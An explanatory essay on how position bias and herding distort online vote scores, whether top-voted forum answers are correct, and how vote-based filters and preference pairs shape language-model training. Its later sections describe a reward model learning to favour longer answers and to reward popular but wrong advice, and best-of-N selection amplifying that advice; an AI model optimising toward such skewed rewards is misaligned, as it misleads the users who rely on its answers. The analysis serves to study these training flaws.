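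Without the label, the best fit was r = 0.28 and p = 0.05. The label made people guess less, lowering r to 0.08, and defer more, raising p to 0.21. Because the answers were in random order, s averages one half, and the formula gives 51.8% without the label and 59.7% with it, close to the observed figures. These values imply that 32% of choices without the label and 27% with it did not depend on the quality of the answers.

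Position bias also varied by question. With the label, p was about 0.36 for counting dots but only 0.15 for comparing shapes and lines.

### When a better answer stays in second place

Suppose that p = 0.2 and that the worse answer is already on top. Leaving aside random votes, which split evenly, 20% of voters choose the top answer automatically and 80% judge for themselves. The better answer can win more than half the votes only if 0.8 times its share of the unbiased voters is more than 0.5. It therefore needs the support of more than 62.5% of them. In general, the share it needs is

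s > 1 / (2(1 − p))

where s now stands for the share of unbiased voters who prefer the better answer. A majority of 60% isn't enough. With r = 0.09, the value in the researchers' simulations, the better answer would get 48.2% of the votes in second place but 66.4% in first place. After 1,000 votes with the worse answer on top throughout, it would be about 36 votes behind, although most people who judged for themselves preferred it.

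A small lead can still disappear by luck, after which the better answer benefits from being on top. If ties put either answer first at random, the formula gives these chances that the better answer eventually takes the lead for good:

| Head start of the worse answer | Chance that the better answer wins |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 10 votes | 44% |
| 200 votes | almost zero |

More votes do not solve this problem. In simulations of up to 20,000 votes, Burghardt and colleagues found that the worse answer could still end up ranked first in close contests.

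If 70% of unbiased voters prefer the better answer, it gets 55.5% of the votes even when ranked second, so it will eventually lead. But if the other answer starts 200 votes ahead, catching up would take about 1,800 more votes, and many threads become inactive before then.

At p = 0.2, this threshold means that popularity reliably puts an exactly right answer first only when the other answer is off by more than about 0.64 standard deviations of people's guesses, on a logarithmic scale. This fits the music market, where crowds separated the best songs from the worst but not the ones in between. With the stronger position bias for counting dots, the better answer would need votes from 78% of unbiased voters. If p reached 0.5, no answer would be certain to rise, however good it was.

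Reddit voting is more complicated than this because readers can vote for several comments or none. They may also never reach the lower comments, which would make it harder for a good late comment to rise than the formula suggests.

### Working backwards from the votes

If p and r are known, we can estimate s by solving the formula for it. In the 60% example, the better answer gets 48.2% of the votes while ranked second. Subtracting 4.5 points for random votes and dividing by 0.728, the share of voters who judge for themselves, gives an s of 60%. Because that is more than half, the answer should be ranked first.

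Burghardt and colleagues built a ranking method on this idea, called RAICR ("Rectifying Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking"). For each answer, it counts the votes the answer received while it was first and while it was last, and all the votes cast during each period. It then finds the value of s that best fits those counts.

In simulations, RAICR did at least as well as popularity ranking, and often did better after 20 to 50 votes. After 20,000 votes it was nearly always right. It also beat ranking the most recently chosen answer first. That method can't get stuck, but in the 60% example it would show the better answer first only 59% of the time.

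Identifying the better answer in a close contest takes many votes, however. The better answer would need about 190 votes for an estimate of 60% to be two standard errors above 50%, whereas the average Reddit post or comment in 2022 received about eight. Burghardt and colleagues accept that few methods can rank unpopular pages accurately.

The method also depends on a reasonable value for p. When the researchers assumed 0.2 but the true value was 0.1, it did slightly worse than popularity ranking after 20,000 votes if both answers started level. In most other cases it did better, even with the wrong value. The researchers tested it only with two answers and simulated voters. The method recovers what unbiased voters would prefer, so if most of them believe in rice, it will put rice first with more confidence.

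### Correcting real votes on 120 sites

Stack Exchange's public data include the order in which people voted, so researchers can reconstruct roughly what each voter saw. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, used this to estimate how people would have voted if an answer had been in a different position and had different earlier votes. Their model of a vote is

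P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Here q is the answer's quality, R summarizes how positive its earlier votes are, L is its length relative to other answers, and D is its position on the page. The weights λ, ν and β, which the researchers estimated from the data, set how much each of these matters. The last term is β/2 for the first answer, β/3 for the second and β/7 for the sixth, so position matters most near the top.

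After fitting the model, the method (CVA) averages the predicted votes over many possible positions and vote histories, so that all answers are compared under the same conditions. In a small invented example, two answers each received three upvotes, one always while in first place and the other always while in second. CVA gave the answer in second place a slightly higher quality, 0.486 against 0.466, because upvotes are harder to get in a lower position.

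The method assumes that length is the only thing that affects both an answer's position or earlier votes and the next person's vote. This assumption fails if a famous author's name attracts both early and later votes, and CVA will then count her fame as quality. The model also predicts only whether a vote will be up or down. It leaves out people who read an answer without voting, because Stack Exchange's data do not show who read what. That is a serious gap if position affects votes mainly by changing which answers people read.

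Liu and colleagues fitted the model to the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities, using votes up to October 2022 on questions with at least five answers. They had no record of the answers' true quality, so they used two substitutes: how positive the comments under an answer were, and how helpful the language model GPT-4o rated the answer. They compared CVA with the raw score and with an older method, the Chinese Voting Process, which corrects for herding but not for position. CVA matched the substitutes best in about three-quarters of the communities.

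The table shows the agreement with GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings in four communities, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones:

| Community | Raw score | Herding correction only | CVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Ask Ubuntu | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| MathOverflow | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Philosophy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The improvement is fairly consistent, but the agreement is still weak. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.26 means that CVA and GPT-4o put about 63% of pairs of answers in the same order. For the raw score on the politics site, the figure is 54%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

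Some of the disagreement probably comes from having too few votes. Liu and colleagues also generated artificial votes from their own equation, so they knew the true quality and their model was correct by design. On simulated data resembling the politics site, which has about 17 votes per answer, τ still reached only 0.49.

The rest could be due to the votes or the judge. GPT-4o received comments with each answer and instructions to consider them, so the two substitutes are not independent. The answer's score and position may also have influenced the commenters. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The results show that corrected votes are closer to a language model's assessment of helpfulness, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with experts who had not seen the votes.

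Communities also differed in their biases. Mathematical communities tended to follow earlier votes but were less sensitive to an answer's position, while politics and philosophy showed the opposite pattern. A correction fitted to one site may therefore fail on another.

### Which distortions can be undone?

The effect of position on which answer people choose is the easiest to correct. A site needs to record the order of the answers at each vote and show some visitors a random order, so that it can measure how many people choose the top answer regardless of which answer it is. To correct for some answers being read more than others, it also needs to know how many people saw each one. It can't calculate what people would have thought of an answer they never scrolled down to, so it has to show new answers near the top to at least some visitors.

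Herding is harder to undo because some people are more easily influenced than others. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, studied this mathematically for star ratings. In their model, a person gives the rating

R = λx + (1 − λ)r

where x is the average she sees, r is the rating she would have given alone, and λ is how far the average sways her. (These letters have different meanings from those in the earlier formulas.) If λ is unrelated to people's own opinions, early distortions fade and the average settles at its true value. Otherwise the error can be permanent.

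For example, suppose that half of a hotel's guests think it deserves five stars and rate it that way. The other half think it deserves one star, but give a rating halfway between one star and the displayed average. The average of the guests' own opinions is 3, but the displayed average settles at about 3.67, however many guests rate the hotel. If guests instead give the displayed average more weight the further it is from their own view, and opinions are polarized, the rating can settle at either of two very different values, and the first few ratings may determine which.

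This work is theoretical and uses simulations rather than real raters. But it implies that a site can't correct for herding by subtracting a standard amount from every total. The site would need ratings from some people who had not seen the average, or at least the full sequence of votes and a believable model of who follows whom.

No one can make these corrections from final scores alone. Stack Exchange publishes its vote histories, so outsiders can attempt some of them. Reddit does not release the times of its votes, so only Reddit could try them on its own posts.

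## Are the highest-voted answers usually correct?

Even if a site removed the effects of position and herding from its votes, they would be good evidence only if the voters tended to be right. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out how much that tendency matters.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that decides by majority between two options, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives his two assumptions. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is more than one half. The voters are also independent, so whether one is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. If both assumptions hold, the chance that the majority is right grows with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

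With n voters, that chance is the sum of

C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k larger than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The same sum produces the earlier figures for 101 voters, along with those for smaller groups:

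| Voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If 101 voters each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the expected number of correct votes is 60.6, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the expected number. If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, adding voters makes a wrong result more certain. A large vote therefore makes an answer more credible only if the voters are more likely than not to be right on that question, and nobody can tell that from the vote count.

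### What correlated votes are worth

Hiding vote scores stops readers from copying each other, but it does not make their votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters usually share evidence, concepts and circumstances, which tends to make them right or wrong together. For example, two readers may both upvote an answer recommending rice because they once read the same magazine tip.

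Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, published a formula for the cost of such correlation in 1965. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply it to teams of AI agents. If every pair among n votes has correlation r, the votes carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 1,000 votes and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. A hundred votes with the same correlation are worth 9.2, so the next 900 add less than one. However many people vote, the result never exceeds 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, came to a similar conclusion about numerical estimates: a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

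A correlation of 0.1 between readers is easy to miss. If readers are right 60% of the time, a reader's chance of being right is 64% when another reader is right and 54% when the other is wrong. Yet this correlation would cut the accuracy of a majority vote of 1,000 readers from nearly 100% to roughly 75%.

AI voters could be worse than human ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that after 30 copies of a language model debated hard multiple-choice questions with each other, their answers were about as varied as those of 1.2 independent agents. If many accounts in a thread run the same model, the votes after the first may add almost no information.

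### Questions that mislead most people

Votes also become correlated when some questions mislead most readers. Suppose that each reader is right 70% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 20% of the time on the fifth, where a popular belief is false. Each reader is right 60% of the time overall. A crowd of thousands, each judging alone, does better because it gets the four questions right, but it gets the fifth wrong, and adding more readers would not raise its accuracy above 80%. The wrong answers also win by a larger margin, about 80 to 20, compared with 70 to 30 for the right ones, so an AI system that ranked answers by margin would rank the wrong ones highest.

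More voters can lower accuracy. If readers are right 95% of the time on 40% of questions and 45% of the time on the rest, one reader is right 65% of the time, but a very large crowd is right only 40% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an amended theorem that excludes such cases. It assumes that questions on which voters have a 55% chance of being right are at least as common as those on which they have a 45% chance, and likewise for every other distance from 50%. Larger groups then do better than smaller ones, but even a huge group can be wrong. To investigate whether a subreddit's readers meet that assumption, researchers must compare votes with some outside standard.

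### Do true posts score higher than false ones?

Bond and Garrett (2023), in *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit*, studied links to news stories posted on Reddit from 2016 to 2018. They searched the direct replies for links to three fact-checkers (PolitiFact, Snopes and the Washington Post's) and labeled each post with the fact-check's verdict. This gave them 10,308 fact-checked posts. True posts had a mean score of 3,510, compared with 1,770 for false ones, and drew more comments (930 compared with 582). In contrast, earlier researchers had found that false stories spread farther and faster than true ones on Twitter.

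The gap is large, but voters may not have recognized the false posts on their own. Every post in this comparison had a reply that linked to a fact-check. The data don't include the times of the votes, so readers may have turned away from the false posts only after seeing the fact-check. The comments do have times, and their pattern fits this explanation. Discussion of false posts sped up until the fact-check arrived, then slowed more quickly than discussion of true posts. Bond and Garrett also collected 18,073 threads that linked to the same stories but had no fact-check among the replies. In those threads, true posts averaged 61 comments and false posts 87, a difference that was not statistically significant. Comment counts may not track votes, but much of the advantage of true posts probably came from the fact-checks, or from the kind of thread in which people post them.

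The size of the audience could also contribute. Two subreddits, r/politics and r/The_Donald, supplied about a quarter of the posts, while in r/conspiracy 62% of the threads were about false stories. If true stories more often went to large subreddits, they would score higher even among readers who did not care about truth. Moderation looks less important, because although moderators removed more of the posts with fact-checks, posters deleted fewer of them, and the combined losses were about the same for true and false posts. The true and false labels are rough, since the researchers did not confirm that each fact-check was about the linked story. Such mistakes would normally shrink a difference instead of creating one.

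Even if the whole gap reflects good judgment, a mean score of 1,770 is very high for Reddit, so a developer who filters training data by score would keep many of the false posts. The corrections scored far lower. Replies that linked to a "false" verdict averaged 27, compared with 42 for replies that linked to a "true" one.

The pattern may also be specific to Reddit. *The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers* reports that users of a Taiwanese forum reposted true threads about vaccines 2.39 times on average and misinformation 2.33 times, which is no real difference.

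Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, used a different standard. He recorded the votes on articles in five subreddits and on Hacker News every ten minutes for two weeks in 2014. From these he estimated the score each article would have received if the site had shown articles in random order and without scores. His model treats the number of votes in ten minutes as a Poisson variable, the usual choice for counts, with the mean

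exp(position + article + a · age + b · log(score))

Stoddard measured quality with the article term, the part of the voting that position, age and the visible score do not explain. He tested the model on the music market of Salganik and colleagues. After fitting it to the worlds that ranked songs by downloads, he predicted 80% of the variation in downloads among visitors who saw the songs in random order without counts. On the real sites, the rank correlation between estimated quality and final score ranged from 0.54 in r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News.

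This is good evidence that position and herding do not completely scramble the order of the articles people see. But quality here means appeal to voters, and a false story can appeal to them strongly. The two news subreddits, where truth matters most, had the lowest correlations. Both numbers also come from the same votes, which probably inflates their agreement. Articles that sank at once are missing too. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News in those two weeks, only 1,500 ever reached the top ranking.

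### How good is the medical advice?

Doctors can grade health advice without looking at votes. In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) asked 17 people, eight of them doctors, to rate 25 threads on diabetes, HIV and chickenpox from Reddit, the parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), 52% of the ratings were 1 or 2 and 13% were 4 or 5. Reddit received the most 1s (33 of its 150 ratings) and the most 5s (seven).

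These results support the reliability of forums more than the reliability of votes. The raters judged whole threads, which the researchers had picked by hand, and nobody compared the ratings with vote scores. A whole thread can be sound because its replies correct each other. When a mother on Mumsnet asked about exposing a five-month-old to chickenpox, some parents saw little harm and others called it dangerous. After reading all the replies, she concluded that the ideal age was two to six years. An AI system that takes one comment from such a thread may pick one from a parent who saw little harm.

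Users also don't reliably correct misinformation. *The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction* examined 144 threads in online mental-health communities and found misinformation in 113 of them, and nobody corrected it in 84 of those. By contrast, *Information Sharing in Neurosurgery Topics Among Pediatric Patients and Loved Ones* found no obvious misinformation in Reddit discussions of brain and spine surgery for children. Users in those discussions mostly described their own experience and told each other to ask a doctor.

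*Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) covers 300 requests for a diagnosis, each with a photograph, from r/SkinCareAddiction and r/DermatologyQuestions. For each request, three dermatologists assessed the highest-voted comment that named a diagnosis. The comments' mean accuracy was 3.28 out of 5, and 31% named a condition that none of the three dermatologists had suggested. On a scale of how misleading or dangerous the comments were, where 5 is worst, the mean was 2.33.

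Those scores are middling, and the dermatologists were unsure of the answers. All three gave the same diagnosis for only 52% of the posts, and they had no examination or biopsy to settle the rest. A comment could therefore match one dermatologist's diagnosis and still be wrong. The dermatologists also saw the comment while making their diagnoses, which may have biased them towards it. But given the quality of the photographs, a commenter may sometimes have been right when all three were wrong.

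More importantly, nobody graded the lower-ranked comments, so the grades don't show whether voters picked out better advice. Voters did if those comments would have averaged 2.5 for accuracy, but not if they would have averaged 3.3.

The writer's training may be a better guide to accuracy than votes. In *Evaluating the quality of social media content*, posts about a liver disease by health professionals earned 78% of the available marks for accuracy, while those by other people earned 55%. A vote score doesn't show who wrote a comment or who voted for it, although r/DermatologyQuestions verifies some medical professionals.

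### Code that works but is not secure

In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that insecure Stack Overflow answers scored higher on average than secure ones, even though programmers seem well placed to judge answers because they can run the code. The study covered answers that used the programming language Java for tasks such as encrypting data or checking a server's identity. The researchers labelled the code by fixed rules. For example, they counted code that accepts any server's certificate as insecure because an attacker can pose as the server. The 644 insecure answers had a mean score of 14, compared with 5 for the 785 secure answers.

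The mean scores suggest that voters preferred insecure code, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.97 on a rank test, which checks whether one kind of answer tends to score higher than the other). A few insecure answers with very high scores probably account for the gap in means. Of five types of task, only code for random numbers showed a significant difference in scores (21 for insecure answers against 1, p = 0.04), and it made up 2% of the sample. Five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 18% of the time.

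The data do support a weaker conclusion, that votes did not help distinguish secure code from insecure code. On Stack Overflow, the person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted, but 239 of the 536 accepted answers (45%) were insecure, the same share as among all the answers. Of the 208 answers written by users with at least 20,000 reputation points, which people earn mainly through upvotes, 34% were insecure.

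Threads with insecure answers had about twice as many views as threads with secure ones (36,580 against 18,713). If scores rose in proportion to views, the secure answers would have averaged about 10 with the larger audience, so views could explain more than half of the gap in scores. Insecure answers were also slightly older, so they had longer to collect votes. The sample contains only code that appeared at least twice on the site, which favours widely viewed answers. Fischer and colleagues compared answers to different questions, so their figures don't show how often an insecure answer beat a secure one in the same thread.

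Stack Overflow answers posted sooner after the question tend to score higher, and not only on security topics. *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow* (2026) examines 59,398 answers and reports a rank correlation of −0.50 between an answer's delay and its usefulness score, one of the strongest associations in the data. Quick answers may be better, but they also have more time to collect votes.

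Acceptance also attracts votes. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) describes a study by Gantayat and colleagues, who found that after the asker accepted an answer, people voted for it over rivals that had previously scored as high or higher. A single asker, who often did not know the answer, can therefore change the ranking.

The answerer's skill, by comparison, has a small effect. *Using digital traces to analyze software work* (2025) measured skill by how many questions on a subject a person had answered. It looked only at the first answer to each question and found that 10% more skill raised the chance of that answer becoming the top-voted one by 0.1 percentage points. If larger differences follow the same pattern, doubling a person's skill would add less than one percentage point.

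Even in mathematics, people do not vote on correctness alone. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which texts people prefer, including which answers get votes on Stack Exchange's mathematics site. They compared a model that read the full text with the best set of automatic checks and written criteria they could find. In mathematics, the checks and criteria missed between 8% and 26% of the predictable preference, depending on the task. Across all subjects, community votes were harder to capture this way than the choices of editors and judges. The researchers found that such gaps arise when work is novel, surprising or clearly written, which a wrong answer can also be.

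### Does it matter whether voters can check the answer?

A plausible explanation for these results is that votes work well when readers can check an answer immediately, and badly when the harm is hidden, delayed or technical. The security answers are a good test because the same code has both visible and hidden effects for programmers. Switching off the certificate check makes a connection error disappear within seconds. An attack that exploits the missing check may come years later or never, and it would harm the program's users, who don't vote on Stack Overflow.

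Fischer and colleagues think people upvoted this code mainly because it was simple and removed the error. The most-copied insecure code in their sample appeared in 32 answers, and askers accepted 13 of them. One of the 32 carried a warning against using the code in a finished product, six had comments about the weakness, and the other 25 had no warning.

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues found security-related code from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of 1.3 million Android apps. Of the apps containing this code, 97.9% had at least one insecure snippet.

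The Reddit fact-checks fit the explanation too. When a reply linked to a verdict, readers could check the story in a minute, and false posts did worse. Without such a link, true and false posts drew similar numbers of comments. The explanation also fits the stronger position bias that Burghardt and colleagues found for counting dots, presumably because dots are hard to check at a glance.

Hidden harm can't be the whole explanation. For most voters to prefer a wrong answer, it also has to appeal to them more than the right one. Flaws are equally hard to see in all kinds of security code, yet 70% of the answers about secure connections were insecure, compared with 6% of those about public-key encryption. These are shares of the answers people wrote, not of votes, but they suggest that hidden flaws become common when a shortcut makes an error message go away. The votes had no clear relation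 to security in either direction, as one would expect if voters cannot see the flaw and judge the code by other things.

There is less evidence that votes favor correct answers where readers can check them. The natural test is to compare the scores of working and broken code, but none of these researchers did so. *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (2025), which modelled the quality of code on Stack Overflow, gives mixed evidence. The community seemed to pay more attention to better code, but longer code had more rule violations, and questions with more answers had more errors in their code.

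A better test would have experts grade every answer in a sample of threads without seeing the votes. They could then compare the top-voted answer with a random one from the same thread, separately for questions whose answers readers can check and those they can't. Without that comparison, a high success rate for top-voted answers could just mean that most answers on the site are good.

### When is a majority likely to be wrong?

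A small calculation helps to separate ignorance from shared error. Suppose that a thread has two answers and that a share k of the voters know which is right. The others do not know, and each picks the wrong answer with probability w. The right answer gets more than half the votes if k + (1 − k)(1 − w) > 1/2, which means

k > 1 − 1/(2w)

| Uninformed voters who pick the wrong answer | Share of informed voters that the right answer needs |
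|---|---|
| 50% | more than 0% |
| 60% | more than 17% |
| 80% | more than 38% |
| 95% | more than 47% |

If the uninformed voters split evenly, their votes cancel out and a few experts decide the result. But this takes many votes. If 2% of voters are experts, the right answer gets 51% of the votes, and it would take about 10,000 votes, compared with Reddit's average of about eight, for this lead to be two standard errors.

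If 80% of uninformed voters believe that rice will save a wet phone, more than 38% of all voters must know better for the correct answer to win. A subreddit for repair technicians might have that many informed voters, but a general one about phones probably would not. The majority is therefore most likely to be wrong when few voters know the subject and the others lean the same way, because of a familiar belief, a quick fix or an answer they would like to be true. A reply that shows readers how to check the claim, as the fact-checks on Reddit did, increases the share of informed voters even if the same people vote.

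A wrong answer keeps its high rank longer when the people it harms never return to downvote it. Someone who left a wet phone in rice overnight may blame the water when the phone fails a month later, and someone with a misdiagnosed rash may see a doctor and forget the thread.

Votes also go out of date. In Fischer and colleagues' 2019 sample, six of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 used MD5, a method of computing a short fingerprint of a file or password, and four used an old version of the standard for secure connections. The researchers date the discovery of the weaknesses in both to 2011 and 2012, so an early upvote may have been reasonable, but it still counts towards the score. New answers can also repeat old advice. The malware Flame exploited the weakness in MD5 in 2012, but the number of new answers that used MD5 did not peak until 2014.

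## What do language models learn from votes during training?

A wrong answer at the top of a thread misleads its readers. If a developer trains a language model on votes, the same answer could also affect the model's replies to people who never visit the site. How much of the error reaches those replies depends on how the developer uses the votes. The developer can use them to filter the text the model is trained on, or as preference data that marks one of two texts as better.

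### Votes as a filter

The best-known filter of this kind selected the training data for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe the dataset, WebText, as millions of web pages. OpenAI collected the links in Reddit posts and kept those with at least 3 karma, Reddit's word for a score. According to OpenAI's *gpt 2*, the threshold was a rough sign that other users had found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny". OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* adds that the posts ran up to December 2017, and that OpenAI removed duplicate links and left out Wikipedia.

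The threshold is low because a Reddit post starts with a score of 1 and needs only two more upvotes than downvotes to reach 3. At least half of the posts in Glenski and Weninger's experiment ended below 3, so a single random upvote could often have decided whether a page was included in the training data. Many of the voters probably hadn't opened the page.

This filter may be good enough for removing spam, but it doesn't select for truth, as the high scores of false news stories in Bond and Garrett's sample showed. But it also limits the influence of votes. The model isn't trained on the scores, and a page from a post with 3 karma counts as much as one from a post with 30,000. The filter also selected the linked pages, not the comments under the posts. The rice comment would not have entered WebText this way, although a magazine article recommending rice could have.

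### Votes as preference data

Votes play a more direct role in preference data. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of human judgments needed to train a preference model, also called a reward model. They first trained it on pairs of texts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on a smaller set of pairs for the task at hand.

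For Stack Exchange, they gave each answer a new score:

log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Here "upvotes" must mean upvotes minus downvotes, because the researchers gave an answer a score of −1 when its upvote count was negative. They then paired answers to the same question that had different scores and labelled the higher-scoring answer as better, which produced 5.8 million training pairs.

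The logarithm removes some weak comparisons. Answers with 8 and 10 upvotes both score 3, so they don't form a pair. But answers with 0, 1 and 2 upvotes score 0, 1 and 2, so a single vote can still create a label where the evidence is weakest. Acceptance raises the score about as much as doubling the upvotes, although the accepted answers in Fischer and colleagues' security sample were no safer than the rest.

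Askell and colleagues made 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, each pair from a single thread, and labelled the comment with more upvotes as better. They took the comments from about fifty subreddits that they believed had the best content. The list includes r/askscience and r/AskHistorians, but also r/Showerthoughts and r/SkincareAddiction. r/SkincareAddiction is one of the two subreddits where dermatologists gave the top-voted diagnoses middling ratings.

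Neither rule accounts for when people posted their answers. If an answer has more votes because it was the only one for three hours, the training data mark it as preferred.

After the first stage of training, models needed fewer examples to learn tasks such as judging summaries. However, the researchers found that training on the exact order of the votes could hinder this learning. They got better results by splitting each comparison into two separate examples, one labelling the higher-scoring text "good" and one labelling the other "bad". With 500 pairs in the second stage, this improved accuracy by about five percentage points on average.

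One study tested the hypothesis that a model trained on a ranking has to unlearn parts of it later, using symbols in an invented order. Models that had first learned a slightly scrambled order then learned the correct one faster than models that had not learned any order before. When the first order was scrambled enough, they learned the correct one more slowly than those models. Later training can therefore overwrite an order learned from votes, but it needs more examples if the votes were badly wrong.

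### What a rule about timing can fix

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built from Reddit, addresses the head start of early comments. It contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits where people ask for help or explanations. One comment counts as preferred only if it has a higher score and its author did not post it before the other. This leaves out every pair in which the earlier comment won. (One line of the dataset's description states the rule backwards, but its introduction and the field recording the time between the comments agree with the version given here.)

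In the wet-phone thread, each comment scored higher than the ones posted after it, so the rule discards all three pairs. A model would not learn from this thread whether rice is better than moving air.

An invented example shows what the rule does over many threads. Suppose that each thread has a right and a wrong comment, and that either is equally likely to come first. If voters tend to recognize the right one, it might get the higher score 90% of the time when posted first and 60% of the time when posted second. Now suppose instead that the wrong comment has these same advantages because it appeals to voters more. The share of pairs with the correct label is then:

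| | Voters lean towards the right comment | Voters lean towards the wrong comment |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 75% | 25% |
| Only pairs in which the later comment won | 86% | 14% |

The rule keeps only 35% of the pairs in both cases. It brings the labels closer to what voters prefer, so the labels become more accurate when voters tend to be right and less accurate when voters tend to be wrong.

It also does not remove all differences in exposure. A comment posted one minute after another has almost as much time to collect votes, and a later comment can get more readers than an earlier one if an early upvote moves it up the page. Citing the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, the dataset's creators acknowledge that herding remains and that independent voters might have produced different labels. They also warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

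### How a wrong answer could pass through a reward model

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, set out the usual way to train a reward model on such pairs. The model gives each answer a number r, its reward. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is then

P = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log P.

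Suppose the data include many threads about wet phones, and the rice answer outscored the moving-air answer in 80% of them. At first the model gives both answers the same reward, so P is 50%. If nothing else distinguishes the answers, the best fit is P = 80%, which requires a difference in reward of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. As the difference approaches that value, the average of −log P falls from 0.69 to 0.50, so the model improves by this measure while learning to reward bad advice.

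The calculation leaves out the size of each win, so a score of 60 against 8 counts the same as 9 against 8. This can turn a modest majority into a strong preference. If 101 independent voters each have a 60% chance of choosing rice, Condorcet's arithmetic puts rice ahead in about 98% of threads. A model trained on those wins would learn a difference in reward of about 3.9, compared with 0.4 for a model trained on the individual votes.

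When most voters favor a wrong answer, it earns a higher reward than the correct one. Random errors, such as those from lucky first votes, are less harmful because over many threads they shrink the reward gap between correct and wrong answers without reversing it.

The developer can then use the reward model to choose between answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose 30% of the language model's answers recommend rice, and these always get a higher reward than the others. With four answers, the system recommends rice 76% of the time, because one such answer is enough. With sixteen, it does so 99.7% of the time.

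The developer can also use the rewards to train the language model itself. In the method Wang and colleagues used, the model writes a group of answers to a question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If three answers out of ten recommend rice, each of the three has an advantage of 1.53 and the other seven have −0.65. Because of the division, these values would be the same whether the rewards differed by 0.1 or 1.39. A separate penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its earlier version.

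In practice, the answers would also differ in length, tone and detail, and these differences could matter more than the advice about rice. Wang and colleagues found that their reward model learned about length first. Early in training, it predicted 82% of votes correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. With more data, its accuracy rose in cases where the shorter answer had won and stayed about the same in the others.

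A reward model can also correct some of the voters' errors through generalization. If voters favour correct answers on most subjects, the model may learn to reward correctness and apply this to answers about wet phones, provided it has already learned from other text that rice does not work. But if voters often prefer quick, confident fixes, it may learn to reward those as well. Experiments are needed to determine which tendency is stronger.

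### Do votes teach models to recognize correct answers?

The WorldPM experiments provide the best evidence that votes can be useful. Wang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained the same model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. They then tested it on pairs of AI-written answers, one correct and one incorrect, to questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

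| Source of the votes | Share of pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.1% |
| Reddit | 59.4% |
| Quora | 57.7% |

All three results are above chance, so a model can learn something about correctness from votes, but they are too low for it to judge reliably.

The researchers then trained models of different sizes on 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. They counted acceptance by the asker as one extra upvote and described no rule about timing. With more pairs, models of every size got better at detecting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. On questions with definite answers, the largest model (72 billion parameters) improved on every test, and the smallest (1.5 billion) improved on none. Larger models may already store more of the correct answers and learn from the votes to use them.

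Pairs of answers one or two votes apart seemed about as useful for training as pairs more than ten votes apart. This could be because, although a one-vote lead is weak evidence about any single answer, many of the errors are random and cancel out over a large number of pairs.

Some errors in the votes did not cancel out. The team removed pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the voters. For Stack Exchange, the only notable gain was in choosing correct answers, which suggests that the votes were more misleading about correctness than about other qualities.

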